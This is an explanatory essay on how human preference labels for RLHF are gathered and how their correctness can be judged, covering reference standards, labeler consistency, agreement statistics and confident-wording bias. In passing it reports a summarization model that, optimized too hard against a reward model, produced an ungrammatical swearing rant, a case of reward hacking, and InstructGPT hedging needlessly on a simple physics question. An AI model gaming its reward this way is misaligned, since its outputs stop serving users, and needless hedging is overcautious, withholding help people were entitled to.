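# Checking whether human preference labels are correct

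## How human preferences are collected and used to train a language model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing text, which teaches it to continue a document but not necessarily to do what someone wants. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, responded with three more story assignments. Developers then train the model further to make it an assistant, and much of this second phase has relied on people who compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.

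The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *preference label* is a recorded judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another, and a *labeler* is a person paid to make that judgment. An *item* is a prompt and the responses to be compared.

Developers ask for comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, and having people write thousands of good answers is slow and expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 that a machine could infer its objective from comparisons between behaviors instead of numerical rewards. The survey notes that comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations, and that the person judging does not have to be good at the task. However, someone who could not have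 written a good answer may also fail to recognize one.

### One item from start to finish

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. One post used as a prompt is from a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, and they plan to cycle half an hour to the beach, though the weather is too poor for swimming.

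Developers next collect responses to each prompt. One language model can produce many different responses to the same prompt, because it can draw each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and developers can also use several models. Stiennon and colleagues print two summaries of the beach post. The first, from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do, but leaves out that this is his first date. The second, from a model already trained on preference labels, mentions that this is his first ever date, the cycling and his nerves, and asks for tips, but leaves out how recently the two met.

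In the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues, a labeler given this pair first reads the summaries without the post and writes down what she takes them to mean. This brings out ambiguities that she might miss once she knows what the post says. Then she reads the post and marks on a nine-point scale how confident she is that one summary is better than the other. The training step uses only which summary she chose, so a choice made with little confidence counts as much as one made with high confidence. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes this reduction to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response as common practice.

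The label joins many others (Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons), and the developers fit a *reward model* to them. A reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. What ties scores to labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

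P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a labeler picks A. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, 88% at two points, and 95% at three.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scale after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

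The developers adjust the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. They do this by minimizing a penalty, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choice. Suppose the reward model currently scores the second beach summary two points above the first. A label favoring the second gives a penalty of 0.13, and a label favoring the first gives a penalty of 2.13. The label that contradicts the scores also changes the parameters much more than the one that agrees with them, whether or not it is a mistake.

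The formula allows for some labels that favor the lower-scoring response. At a gap of two points, it implies that about 12 labels in 100 will do so, but it doesn't identify which 12. In its basic form, it also assumes that all labelers choose according to the same underlying scores. Liu and colleagues note that in practice labelers differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

The last stage needs no labeler. The language model receives a post and writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm (in the early projects, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes has a second term:

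reward = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is the response, π(y) is its probability under the model being trained, and π₀(y) is its probability under the model before this stage. The number β sets the weight of the second term. A response loses reward to the extent that training has made it more probable, which keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

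In its account of the project, OpenAI calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences" and reports that, without enough of that restraint, pushing the score higher eventually makes the summaries worse. In its example, the model summarizes a post by a 28-year-old man asking whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and produces an ungrammatical rant with swearing.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same steps, previously used for summaries, to the prompts that customers submitted to OpenAI's system. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did well enough to make the method standard. Labelers preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and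 labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. However, the main measure of success was again what labelers preferred.

A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues work through the algebra showing that, for the best possible model under the objective above, a response's score equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Subtracting one response's score from another's cancels this term, so developers can put the log ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the labels in one step. DPO uses the same labels, including the incorrect ones.

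Developers also use rewards that don't require a person to label each item. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and a language model can compare responses according to written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Developers still use human labels, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes training after the first phase as having "evolved substantially" beyond human feedback alone, but still gives that feedback a central role. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and criticizes the limited transparency about the process. Outsiders therefore cannot quantify the share of human labels used to train any current commercial model.

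### Who the labelers are and what they are told

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's first attempt to train language models on human preferences, used freelancers supplied by Scale AI, a company that sells labeled data. The labelers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers found mediocre, and the models learned to produce the kind of summaries the labelers preferred.

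For the 2020 project, OpenAI therefore hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale AI and Lionbridge. It avoided open crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where *crowdworkers* pick up small tasks from requesters they may never speak to. OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour rather than per comparison. It also gave them feedback on their choices, a shared chat room for questions, and sometimes a video call to discuss a disagreement. The researchers kept the contractors who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and let the weakest go.

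These groups are small. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers on a screening test. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, drew on 56 contractors from Upwork and the vendor Surge AI, but five of them supplied around half of the data, or about a tenth each on average. One person's habits or misunderstandings could therefore affect a substantial part of the dataset.

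Ouyang and colleagues usually told these generalists to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Developers who want labels on advanced code or medical questions have to hire programmers or physicians, who cost more.

Labelers follow instructions rather than just reporting what they like. For the Reddit summaries, they were given six qualities to consider, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They were also told that there were no firm rules for trading one quality off against another. The second beach summary probably wins on essence, since a first date is the reason the man is asking. But the first is shorter, and a labeler who cared more about concision could choose it without clearly violating the instructions.

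Labelers for InstructGPT judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. The researchers told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A response that competently helps with a dubious request could therefore be preferred under the first instructions and rejected under the second, even if no labeler made a mistake.

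A trained model can also exaggerate what the labeling instructions ask for. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Judging whether a label is right requires knowing what the labeler was supposed to judge, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* warns that developers do not always document or share such decisions.

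### One label per comparison

Most of these comparisons receive only one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput", but they also had each labeler answer some shared questions so they could compare labelers. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, citing cost. In the 2019 project, 5% of the queries received answers from five different labelers.

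A budget for 60,000 labels buys one label each on 60,000 comparisons or three each on 20,000, and developers have mostly judged that the larger variety of examples helps the reward model more. How much wrong labels harm the trained model is disputed. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) notes that reading accounts for much of the expense, so its labelers compared up to three pairs of summaries for each passage they read. This yields more labels for the money, but the labels for a passage all come from the same reader, and a labeler who misread it may get all three wrong.

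Public datasets often lack separate labels from several people for the same item. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of labelers, could not use PRISM, a large collection of people's feedback on many different models, because each conversation has one participant and no two people rated the same item. It also could not use HelpSteer2, which provides combined scores with no record of who gave them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison and had to discard most of one of its source datasets.

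When a comparison has only one label, an error can't be detected from the data. The reward model learns from a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If the labeler misread the post, clicked on the wrong side or was distracted, the entry looks the same as one from a careful labeler. A second label that contradicted the first would at least show that the item needed a closer look.

A reader can sometimes catch a wrong label by checking the facts. Liu and colleagues reproduce an item from PRISM in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018, so anyone with an encyclopedia can confirm the choice. If "chosen" and "rejected" were swapped in that entry, the file would still be correctly formatted,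 but a reader could find the mistake the same way.

The record marks one of the two summaries of the beach post as better than the other. That judgment cannot be looked up in an encyclopedia, so it is unclear how anyone would know whether it is correct.

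## What it means for a preference label to be correct

A label is correct if it matches a *reference standard*, which is another answer to the same question. People call the reference standard the *ground truth* when they take it to be right. *Accuracy* is the share of labels that match it, so a report that labelers were 80% accurate means little unless the reader knows the reference standard. Preference labels have four main possible reference standards, which sometimes favor different responses to the same prompt.

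### Four reference standards

The easiest standard to apply is a checkable fact. When one response is right and the other is wrong, anyone with the necessary book, program or measuring instrument can confirm which is which. A label is correct if it favors the right response, as with the question about the president of South Africa. If both responses are right, or both are wrong, neither label is correct by this standard.

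Another possible standard for correctness is the choice an expert would make given enough time and the proper tools. This is useful when nobody can look up the answer, for example when the responses are two database designs. But an auditor has to specify who counts as an expert and what question the expert answers. A physician judging which response is medically safer may choose differently from one judging which response a frightened patient would understand.

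An auditor can also judge a label by the intent of the people who wrote the instructions, counting it as correct if they would have made the same choice. The written instructions, such as the six qualities listed for the Reddit summaries, are evidence of that intent but rarely settle every case.

The standard for a correct label can also be a preference, either the labeler's own or a population's. A labeler's stable preference is the choice she would make again on another day, with the two responses in the opposite order, or with the question in equivalent words. A population's majority preference is the response that more than half of a specified group would choose.

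A labeler can report her own preference accurately and still disagree with the majority. Suppose a fraction p of the population prefers response A, and the developers pick a labeler at random from that population. If she reports her preference honestly, her label matches the majority's preference with probability max(p, 1 − p). When 60 people in 100 prefer A, about 40% of honest labels are wrong by the majority standard, and more careful labelers would not reduce that share, because every label already matches the labeler's own preference.

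### Four difficult comparisons

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One response is courteous but gives the answer as Sydney, and the other is just "Canberra". A label favoring the courteous response is factually wrong. A geographer would reject it, and so, almost certainly, would the people who wrote the instructions, unless they were only studying tone. But a labeler who believes that Sydney is the capital may choose the courteous response every time she sees the pair, so the label matches her stable preference. If most people share her belief, it also matches the majority preference. If her preference is instead defined as what she would choose if she knew the facts, her label is an error, but an auditor would have to check the facts to find it.

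If two answers are both correct and differ only in style, the facts don't determine which is better. Suppose one response explains in a paragraph why the sky is blue, and the other gives the same explanation in five bullet points. A physicist may have no view about which is better, and the instructions may not mention format. In that case only someone's preference can make a label correct. Stiennon and colleagues had a similar problem with length, and describe their trade-off between a summary's length and its coverage of the post as "an arbitrary decision". Their models had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones by about 5%.

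The correct label is harder to determine when both responses are wrong. For example, a prompt might ask for the product of 17 and 24, which is 408. One response breaks the problem into 340 + 68 but adds incorrectly and gets 398. The other gives 41 with no explanation. Many mathematics teachers would prefer the first response because its method is sound, but another teacher might prefer 41 because it is so obviously wrong that it wouldn't mislead anyone. If the instructions let labelers mark both responses as unacceptable, a label favoring either one is a mistake. If the instructions force a choice, their writers may never have considered which wrong answer they wanted labelers to prefer.

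Suppose a user asks for detailed steps for finding security weaknesses in someone else's app. One response refuses, and the other explains the general approach but leaves out the tools. A fact check can establish whether the explanation is accurate, but not whether the model should have given it. A security specialist can estimate how much the explanation would help an attacker, and might think refusing is pointless if every textbook contains the same material. The instruction writers may want different things at different stages, as with InstructGPT, whose labelers had different priorities in training and in the final evaluation. A population would probably split, since some people would call the refusal cautious and others evasive.

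### Which standard the early projects used

OpenAI's early paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* states that its queries "do not have unambiguous ground truth", especially when the responses are similar. Similar responses were common because the responses being compared came from a single model. Even the researchers, who had a shared understanding of the task, often disagreed with one another. They explained the task to labelers with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own, so the closest thing to a reference standard was the researchers' intent.

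Stiennon and colleagues explicitly used their own judgment as the standard. They defined the task as producing summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the Reddit post to someone who can read only the summary. By this standard, a label is wrong if it differs from the researchers' judgment, even when the labeler has excellent taste, and correct if it repeats one of their oversights. High accuracy would show that the labelers had understood what the researchers wanted, but not that Reddit users would want the same summaries.

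### Accuracy, reliability and validity

It helps to think of labeling as measurement, as *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) recommends. The paper draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. In its account, a team first defines the concept it wants to measure, then devises a procedure to measure it, applies the procedure to each item, and examines the results. For preference labels, the concept might be helpfulness, and the procedure consists of the instructions, the screen that displays the two responses, and the person who reads them.

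*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A labeler who always picks the longer response gives perfectly reliable labels, because she will make the same choice next week, but her labels are not valid if the developers want to measure truthfulness. If the longer response happens to be the true one for 80% of the items in a set, she will be 80% accurate on that set. Her accuracy would fall on a set where the true responses were shorter.

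Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's 2019 project. The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalize copying. Some labelers apparently judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied the article, and the models learned to copy whole sentences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also warns against evaluating a model with the same pool of labelers whose judgments trained it. Success would show that the model fits those judgments, but not that the judgments "capture what we really care about".

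Unreliable labels also limit accuracy. If a labeler judging the same pair chooses A on Monday and B on Friday, at least one of her labels is wrong under any standard with a single fixed answer. Researchers rarely check for this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, only 56 of which reported measuring whether the same person gave the same label twice. Teams much more often measure agreement between different people, who may all have misunderstood the concept in the same way.

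When a label doesn't match the reference standard, the labeler is not always at fault. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of such problems:

- error, where the labeler did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, where the instructions contain too little information to settle the answer;
- impossibility, where the item itself contains too little information;
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on the labeler's values, beliefs or opinions;
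- identity, where the wrong kind of labeler gave the answer, as when a language model answers a question about what people prefer.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its source. If two labelers disagree about the beach summaries because one cares more about concision, the instructions are ambiguous, and training the labelers again on the same instructions wouldn't help. Harvey and colleagues cite another study in which managers treated every label with low agreement as an error and rejected the work of many labelers without paying them. If the instructions were ambiguous, the replacement labelers would have had the same difficulty.

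### The objection that there is nothing to audit

Some researchers reject the idea of a single correct label for most work of this kind. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue this from experiments in which crowdworkers and medical experts read sentences and marked how two terms were related, for instance as a drug and the disease that it treats. They didn't discuss preference labels for language models, but their argument extends to them:

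1. A label can be wrong only if the item has a single correct answer.
2. When people interpret something, several answers are often reasonable.
3. Disagreement between labelers is therefore information about the item, and doesn't show that one of them made a mistake.
4. More detailed instructions and more expert labelers can change the answers without bringing them any closer to a single truth.
5. Deciding which of two responses is better is also interpretation, and usually leaves more room for opinion than a medical sentence does.

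It would follow that preference labels have no true answers for anyone to audit them against.

Aroyo and Welty give examples for the middle steps. One sentence reports that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents show signs of a particular disease. Some annotators marked the agents as the cause, and others marked the disease as a side effect. Both readings look reasonable, and most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. The amount of disagreement was also informative. Annotators all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that described how, when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus.

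Detailed instructions can lead annotators to the wrong label. Aroyo and Welty describe official guidelines that required annotators to place Monica Lewinsky in Washington when the sentence said she had come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. Experts also made mistakes, because they tended to mark a relation they knew to be medically true even when the sentence did not express it.

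Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Two people who differ about whether a comment is toxic may both have given their best judgment. She cites an earlier study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, also criticize the usual notion of ground truth, which they say rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as technical noise.

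I find it hard to get from these examples to the conclusion that there is nothing to audit.

They support the claim that several answers are often reasonable, but the conclusion holds only if this is true of every item. Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" She also distinguishes variation from errors, which have causes such as lapses of attention, and calls telling the two apart an important challenge. Aroyo and Welty also look for bad labels. They set aside the least clear sentences, then classify a worker as low quality if she consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. Their criticism of the experts also assumes that some readings are mistaken.

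A label can be wrong even when there is no single correct answer, because an item with several acceptable answers can still have unacceptable ones. Harvey and colleagues give the example of someone who labels a photo of a tree as a strawberry. A reviewer can tell that this is wrong without knowing the species of the tree.

Most comparisons probably mix factual and evaluative parts, and an auditor can check the factual part. Stiennon and colleagues similarly separated the two when they evaluated their models. Labelers scored each summary for accuracy, meaning how much of what the summary states is in the post, and separately for coverage, coherence and overall quality.

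In the beach post example, the summary that mentions the first date describes the man as "a bit nervous", while he wrote that he was "really nervous". Anyone can find this small inaccuracy by reading the post. The other summary has no comparable error, but it leaves out that this is his first ever date. Which flaw matters more is a value judgment, and the auditor has to take it from the instruction writers or from somebody's preference. Facts settle a comparison only when the factual difference is large enough to outweigh everything else, as with Sydney and Canberra.

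### Whether the labeler has a preference at all

Judging a label by the labeler's own preference assumes that she has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labelers often have no preference, particularly on questions about values. They draw on survey research from the 1960s by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

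Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A label is a *non-attitude* when the labeler has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. *Constructed preferences* fall in between. The labeler forms them on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer. *Genuine preferences* tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues also add a category for *measurement artifacts*, which are answers that reflect confusion about the task or careless reading.

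They propose four checks to tell these apart:

- temporal consistency: does the labeler give the same answer to the same item at a later time?
- framing consistency: does she give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- order consistency: does she make the same choice when the two responses swap places?
- cross-item consistency: does she take a coherent position across different items that involve the same value?

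These checks all require more than one label. Repeating one item is still weak evidence of consistency, because a labeler who guesses between two responses will repeat her choice half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per labeler. A labeler who guessed on 20 repeated items would match 15 or more of her earlier choices about 2% of the time. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

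The researchers applied the temporal check to PRISM, whose participants scored responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical response to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These classifications are their own interpretations, and because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

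The framing check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. In another pair, one person gave 93 and 12 to two versions of a request to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. Only one of those versions asked for "detailed steps", though, so a careful reader might have had some reason to rate them differently.

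Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent labelers can change which prompts the majority judges harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from an equally large random selection of that person's ratings. People below the median on this ratio, the more consistent half, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than people above it. When the researchers removed the less consistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

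This shows that the choice of labelers can change the majority's answer, but it doesn't show that the new answer is more accurate. The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't test whether someone would rate the same prompt the same way twice. A person who thinks some privacy questions are harmless and others dangerous will have a high variance within that theme, and may be drawing the right distinctions. The ratings also concern the harmfulness of prompts, whereas a preference label compares two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not easily use those traits to screen labelers when hiring.

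A labeler may pass every consistency check and still measure the wrong thing. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may make the same choice whenever an item is repeated, so repeated items alone would not show developers that the two are using different criteria.

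## Why agreement between labelers does not establish accuracy

If one labeler takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, developers can discover this by giving both the same items and counting how often they choose the same response. This works even when nobody knows which responses are better. But the count also includes any items where both labelers chose the wrong response, so a high count doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

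### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the percentage of items labeled by both labelers that received the same label from each. In an example from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), two people sort 100 remarks from conversations into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 of the remarks and "request" for 50, so they agree on 70%.

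They would have agreed on some of those remarks by guessing. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of items on which the labelers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often. To estimate c, the analyst assumes that each labeler assigns labels at random in her usual proportions. In the example, one person chose "statement" for 30% of the remarks and the other for 40%. If they labeled at random, they would both choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the remarks and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

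*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D / E

D is the observed disagreement, and E is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels. The two people in the example produced 200 labels, of which 70 were "statement". Two labels drawn from that pool differ about 45.7% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.457, or about 0.34. Alpha and kappa differ slightly even for two labelers with no missing labels, because alpha uses pooled proportions and kappa uses each person's own, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes them as equivalent in that case. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of labelers, with missing labels, and with scales on which a near miss should count as partial agreement. It therefore suits projects in which each item goes to a different handful of people.

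Researchers often attach words such as "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of these coefficients. James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted and recommends publishing a confidence interval with each coefficient.

### When one answer is rare

Developers sometimes ask labelers to mark whether a response is safe, and most responses are. Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 100 responses. Both mark the same 92 as safe and the same 2 as unsafe, and they disagree about the other 6. They agree on 94% of the responses, but on only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them marked unsafe.

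If the six disagreements divide evenly, Ana and Ben have each marked 95 responses safe and 5 unsafe. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the responses by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Artstein and Poesio point out that with the same 95-to-5 proportions, 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

The labels may still be very accurate. If Ana and Ben are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy is 97%, because one of them is right about each of the six disputed responses. The low kappa reflects their trouble with the rare category. They agreed on only two of the eight responses that at least one of them considered unsafe, which is a problem for a developer who wants to find unsafe responses. A third labeler who marked everything safe without reading it would agree with Ana 95% of the time, but his kappa with her would be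 0.

Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare categories. For Ana and Ben, it is about 0.93. Since the same 100 pairs of labels can yield 0.37 or 0.93, a published coefficient means little unless the reader knows which one it is and how common each label was.

The problem mostly disappears when labelers compare two responses, because the labeling software can show them in random order. The better response is then on the left about half the time, so labelers who choose on quality pick each side about equally often. Chance agreement is 50%, and the formula for kappa reduces to:

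κ = 2p − 1

At 70% agreement, kappa is 0.40. Kappa adds no information to percent agreement in this setting, but it helps compare studies with different numbers of options. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle misinformation, two annotators graded sixty model responses on a three-point scale. They also agreed on exactly 70% of the responses, but their kappa was 0.536 because chance agreement is less common with three grades.

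These corrections remove only the agreement that random guessing would produce, so they don't remove agreement between two labelers who make the same mistake for the same reason. If Ana and Ben always choose the longer response, and the software shuffles the order of the responses, they will agree on every item, and their kappa and alpha will both be 1. Artstein and Poesio compare labelers to witnesses, and note that two observers of an event can share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong.

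### The range of accuracy that agreement allows

Two labelers can agree on most items and still be wrong on most of them. Suppose Ana and Ben each label 1,000 items, and each item has two responses, exactly one of which is right. They agree on 72.6% of the items, the rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's labelers. On the 274 items where they disagree, one of them is right and the other is wrong, which gives 274 correct labels. On the 726 items where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those items contribute anything from 0 to 1,452 correct labels. In total, between 274 and 1,726 of their 2,000 labels are correct, which is between 14% and 86%.

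For any agreement rate p, the same reasoning gives:

(1 − p) / 2 ≤ average accuracy of the two labelers ≤ (1 + p) / 2

At 50% agreement, the two labelers' average accuracy lies between 25% and 75%. At perfect agreement, it lies between 0% and 100%. Higher agreement therefore widens the range of possible average accuracy in both directions. These limits apply only to the average, and the two labelers' individual accuracies can differ. At 72.6% agreement, Ana could be right every time and Ben only 72.6% of the time, or the other way round.

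A more sophisticated agreement statistic would not establish accuracy, because any formula that uses only the labels gives the same result whichever responses are correct. If the answer key were reversed, so that every right response became the wrong one, labelers who had been 90% accurate would now be 10% accurate. Their labels would stay the same, and so would percent agreement, kappa and alpha.

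If a developer assumes that Ana and Ben do at least as well as someone flipping a coin, the range at 72.6% agreement narrows to between 50% and 86%. That assumption is reasonable for most sets of items, since trained labelers aren't expected to be wrong most of the time, but agreement alone can't support it. It is also likely to fail on particular kinds of items, such as questions about a common misconception.

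If the labels include a third option, such as "no preference", Ana and Ben can give different labels and both be wrong, so their disagreement no longer guarantees even a small minimum of correct labels.

### What independent errors would imply

To get a single estimate of accuracy out of an agreement rate, the analyst needs to know how the labelers' errors are related. The simplest assumption is that they are independent, meaning that Ben is no more likely to be wrong on an item that Ana got wrong than on any other. If Ana's accuracy is a and Ben's is r, then:

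agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

The product ar is the probability that both are right, and (1 − a)(1 − r) is the probability that both are wrong. If the two are equally accurate, the analyst can solve the equation for a:

a = (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2

If two labelers choose between the same two responses, are equally accurate, and make errors independently, 72.6% agreement implies that each is either about 84% or about 16% accurate. The analyst rules out 16% by assuming that labelers do better than chance.

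| Agreement | Kappa for shuffled pairs | Possible average accuracy | Accuracy of each labeler if errors are independent and equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 20% to 80% | 72.4% |
| 72.6% | 0.45 | 13.7% to 86.3% | 83.6% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 10% to 90% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% to 95% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% to 100% | 100% |

The independent-error estimates are all close to the upper limit because two fairly good labelers whose errors are independent will rarely be wrong on the same item. They are therefore right on nearly every item on which they agree. At 72.6% agreement, Ana and Ben would both be wrong on only about 27 items in 1,000.

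The estimate also depends on the other labeler's accuracy. If Ben is a researcher who is never wrong, then r is 1 and Ana's accuracy equals her rate of agreement with him, 72.6%. If Ben is an ordinary labeler, the same agreement rate implies that Ana's accuracy is higher.

A small sample adds uncertainty. If Ana and Ben share only 100 items, the 95% confidence interval around 72.6% agreement runs from about 64% to 81%, and the implied accuracy from about 76% to 90%. These ranges account for chance in which items they shared, but not for errors that both labelers make.

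Such errors can arise even if Ana and Ben never speak to each other. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 items are ordinary, and each labeler gets 95% of these right. The other 200 are misleading, perhaps because the false response is longer and more confident, and each labeler gets only 20% of these right. Overall, each is 80% accurate. They agree on 860 items, and an analyst who assumed their errors were independent would conclude that each was 92% accurate. The analyst would expect both to be wrong on about 6 items, but both are wrong on 130.

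A developer might respond to the disagreements by throwing out the 140 disputed items. The labelers would then agree on 100% of the remaining items, but only 85% of those labels would be correct, because all 130 shared errors would still be there.

### Confident wording

One likely reason labelers make the same mistakes is that people who can't easily check a fact may judge it by how confidently the response states it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked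 a subset of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Responses crowdworkers marked as containing a factual error | Responses the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out responses that refused the request. The crowdworkers marked errors less often than the researchers in all three groups, and less than a quarter as often when the model had no hidden instruction or an instruction to write assertively. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses and the fewest in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found the reverse. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that they had fewer errors by the researchers' count because they made fewer claims.

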